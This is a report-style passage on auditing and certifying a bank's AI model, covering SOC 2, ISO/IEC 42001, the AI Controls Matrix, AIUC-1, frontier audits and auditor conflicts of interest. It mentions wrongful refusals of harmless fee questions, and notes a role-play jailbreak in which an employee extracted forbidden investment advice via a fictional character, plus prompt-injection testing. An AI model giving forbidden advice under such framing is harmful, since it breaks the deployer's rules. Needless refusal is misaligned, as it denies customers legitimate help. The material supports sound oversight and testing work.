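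If the assistant sometimes recommended bond funds, but the bank's monthly review caught the recommendations and staff corrected them, the certifier might even treat this as a sign that the management system works. A vendor's certificate similarly gives the bank some reason to expect that the vendor will notice a faulty classifier update, but no evidence that a particular update was harmless.

The bank should check which products and offices the certificate covers. It can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists which of the standard's controls it applies and explains why it leaves out the others.

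Independent certifiers issue these certificates, not ISO, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for them. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifiers and is meant to make certifiers competent and consistent. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The US body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. That was before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so a bank can reasonably ask whether the certifier has since adopted the newer requirements.

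### An audit checklist for deployers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1 appeared in June 2026 with the auditing guidelines for AI customers, which fit the bank's position better than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its vendor's audits. At least once a year, the customer should have an independent assessment that covers its own configuration.

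For input and output filters, the auditor checks whether the customer has written a policy for its particular use, regularly tests the filters by attacking them, and improves them based on the results. The auditor also interviews staff about how they respond to changes in the vendor's model and asks for samples such as prompt templates, code history and change tickets.

An auditor could apply this to the bank's rule on investment advice. The evidence file records that an employee got a recommendation by asking on behalf of a character in a novel. The auditor would ask what the bank had changed in the filter since then. If it had changed nothing, the auditor would look for a record that somebody had formally accepted the risk.

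The guidelines on filters don't set a maximum failure rate. A bank whose filter misses 5% of forbidden answers and one whose filter misses half of them could both have a policy, regular test attacks and a list of improvements. The auditor has to judge whether the failure rate is acceptable, which is much easier if the bank set its own limit in advance. The Alliance also has separate material for companies that build AI applications, which the bank should use as well because it built its assistant itself.

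### A certificate that includes attacks

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, and its assessment includes attempts to make them misbehave. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter, and an audit firm collects evidence and writes a report once a year.

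According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the applicant close any gaps and then tests for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. The audit comes last, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A buyer who wants to know how the agent behaved under attack therefore needs AIUC's test results as well as the audit firm's findings.

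AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. A vendor could certify a chatbot that only answers questions, then add a refund tool before selling it to a bank. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also advises looking closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

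In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). This would give a buyer evidence about both how a vendor protects data and how its agent behaves. But a general scheme can't cover a rule the bank wrote for itself unless somebody adds that rule to the tests.

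If the bank had applied for all four schemes and its assistant then told a customer to buy a bond fund, the schemes would treat that mistake very differently.

| Scheme | Version in December 2026 | What the auditor would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Existing criteria; revision in draft | Probably nothing, unless the bank had listed a control on such answers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Whether the bank's procedures caught and corrected the mistake |
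| AI Controls Matrix | 1.1 | Whether the bank had attacked its output filter and fixed the weaknesses |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly updates | Whether a tester could make it happen again, if the tests included investment advice |

### How much an auditor can see

When a bank deploys a vendor's model, an auditor working for the bank can read all the bank's prompts, settings and logs, but can study the model only by sending it queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough for a thorough audit. Queries can reveal a failure, but they seldom show its cause and can't rule out others.

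| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries alone | Measure how often the system fails on chosen inputs |
| Settings and logs | See which safeguard acted, and when somebody changed it |
| Model weights | Calculate which wordings are most likely to defeat the model, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal values |
| Internal documents and interviews | Learn what the developer already knew, which tests it ran and why it released the model |

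An auditor who could only query the model would have been no better able than a customer to recognise Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI development, which the company replaced in June 2026. Seeing the settings would have revealed the safeguard, and interviews could have established why Anthropic chose to hide it. Examining the model's weights alone might not have helped, because some of the methods Anthropic described, such as altering the prompt, leave the original weights unchanged.

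Vendors worry that such access will expose their secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers confidential information on similar terms.

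### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the companies that develop the most capable models, including how they make safety decisions and how they use unreleased systems internally. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The proposal grades the audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor has verified independently.

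AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor would be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

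These levels would help a deployer interpret a vendor's claim that "independent experts confirmed our safeguards". If the experts worked at AAL-1, their conclusion could be wrong because of an error in the data the vendor supplied.

The proposal does not cover audits of companies that deploy other companies' models, but it argues that such an audit is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. This claim is too strong for many of the bank's claims. An auditor can verify the refund limit without knowing anything about the model, and can estimate from a sample how often the assistant recommends an investment. The argument is much more persuasive for very rare failures and for behaviour that appears only in situations the bank never tested.

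On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire external auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is part of a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they have standards to audit against.

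An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A deployer may not see the full results of either kind of audit. Even under the proposal by Brundage and his co-authors, full reports would go only to the audited company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. When the bank next negotiates its contract, it can ask for that summary, details of the auditor's access and any finding that affects a safeguard it relies on. But audits that focus on severe risks may include little about how often a classifier blocks harmless questions about fees.

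### When the audited company pays

In most of these schemes, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose the client, and a company may look for a lenient one. A company could also hire several auditors and show customers only the best result, which would mislead them in the same way as reporting only the best of several test runs.

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates audit preparation, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations.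 It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the materials it supplied were standard templates.

Identical wording can come from templates, so it does not prove on its own that anybody invented evidence. It is still a reason for the bank to read the part of a report that describes the auditor's tests and any failures. If that part could describe any software company, the bank should ask the auditor what it examined. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable.

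Accountants had already warned in February 2026, in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, that the push for high-volume work could reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA then planned to examine more closely, from 1 June, the peer reviews in which accountants check each other's SOC 2 work, according to the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The journal also cautions that a deal with a software supplier can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report faults.

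AIUC has a more unusual conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, who credits Zack Korman with this objection, compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if an agent they had certified and insured caused losses.

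That reply is somewhat convincing for large losses covered by a policy. It is weaker for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as when the assistant wrongly refuses to help and the customer gives up. It doesn't apply to certified agents that AIUC does not insure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC or for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain business if AI auditing spread, but the remedies would restrict auditors as well as developers.

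The bank has the same conflict of interest when it pays for an audit of its own assistant. It can reduce the problem by having its board's audit committee choose the firm, agreeing a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict and filing every report, including any from a firm it later replaced.

### Whether audits find faults and agree with each other

There is good evidence that outside testers can find real faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI that uncovered safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. The UK institute's quick jailbreak of Fable 5 is another example. But these are government bodies with specialist staff, and an ordinary audit firm may find much less. Their success is also little evidence that certificates based mainly on documents are reliable.

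Two auditors might not reach the same verdict on the same system. The independent comparisons of filters rank some of the same products in a different order, and auditors who chose different test messages could disagree just as much without either making a mistake.

The bank can measure the problem by hiring two teams to attack the assistant separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 ways to get investment advice, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, its 10 imply a total of about 20:

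estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. If only two weaknesses had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and the teams would have found only a third of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will probably find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the bank should treat the four remaining weaknesses as a minimum.

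### How long a result stays valid

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year, while a vendor may replace a model within months. A new model makes the certificate less outdated than it may seem, because the certifier examined procedures that should still work when the model changes. Results from tests of behaviour are much more likely to become outdated. If a tester had examined Fable 5 on 10 June 2026 and returned three months later, Anthropic would have made all three of its safeguard changes that summer between the two visits.

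Brundage and his co-authors recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance, examine major releases and serious incidents when they occur, and use software to monitor fast-changing behaviour.

The bank can write the same principle into its contract with an audit firm. The audit report would identify the system version examined, as the bank's evidence file does, and state the conditions under which each conclusion remains valid. The conclusion about investment advice would lapse when the bank moved to a new model, but the one about the $50 limit would stand until somebody changed the refund service or gave the assistant another way to pay customers.
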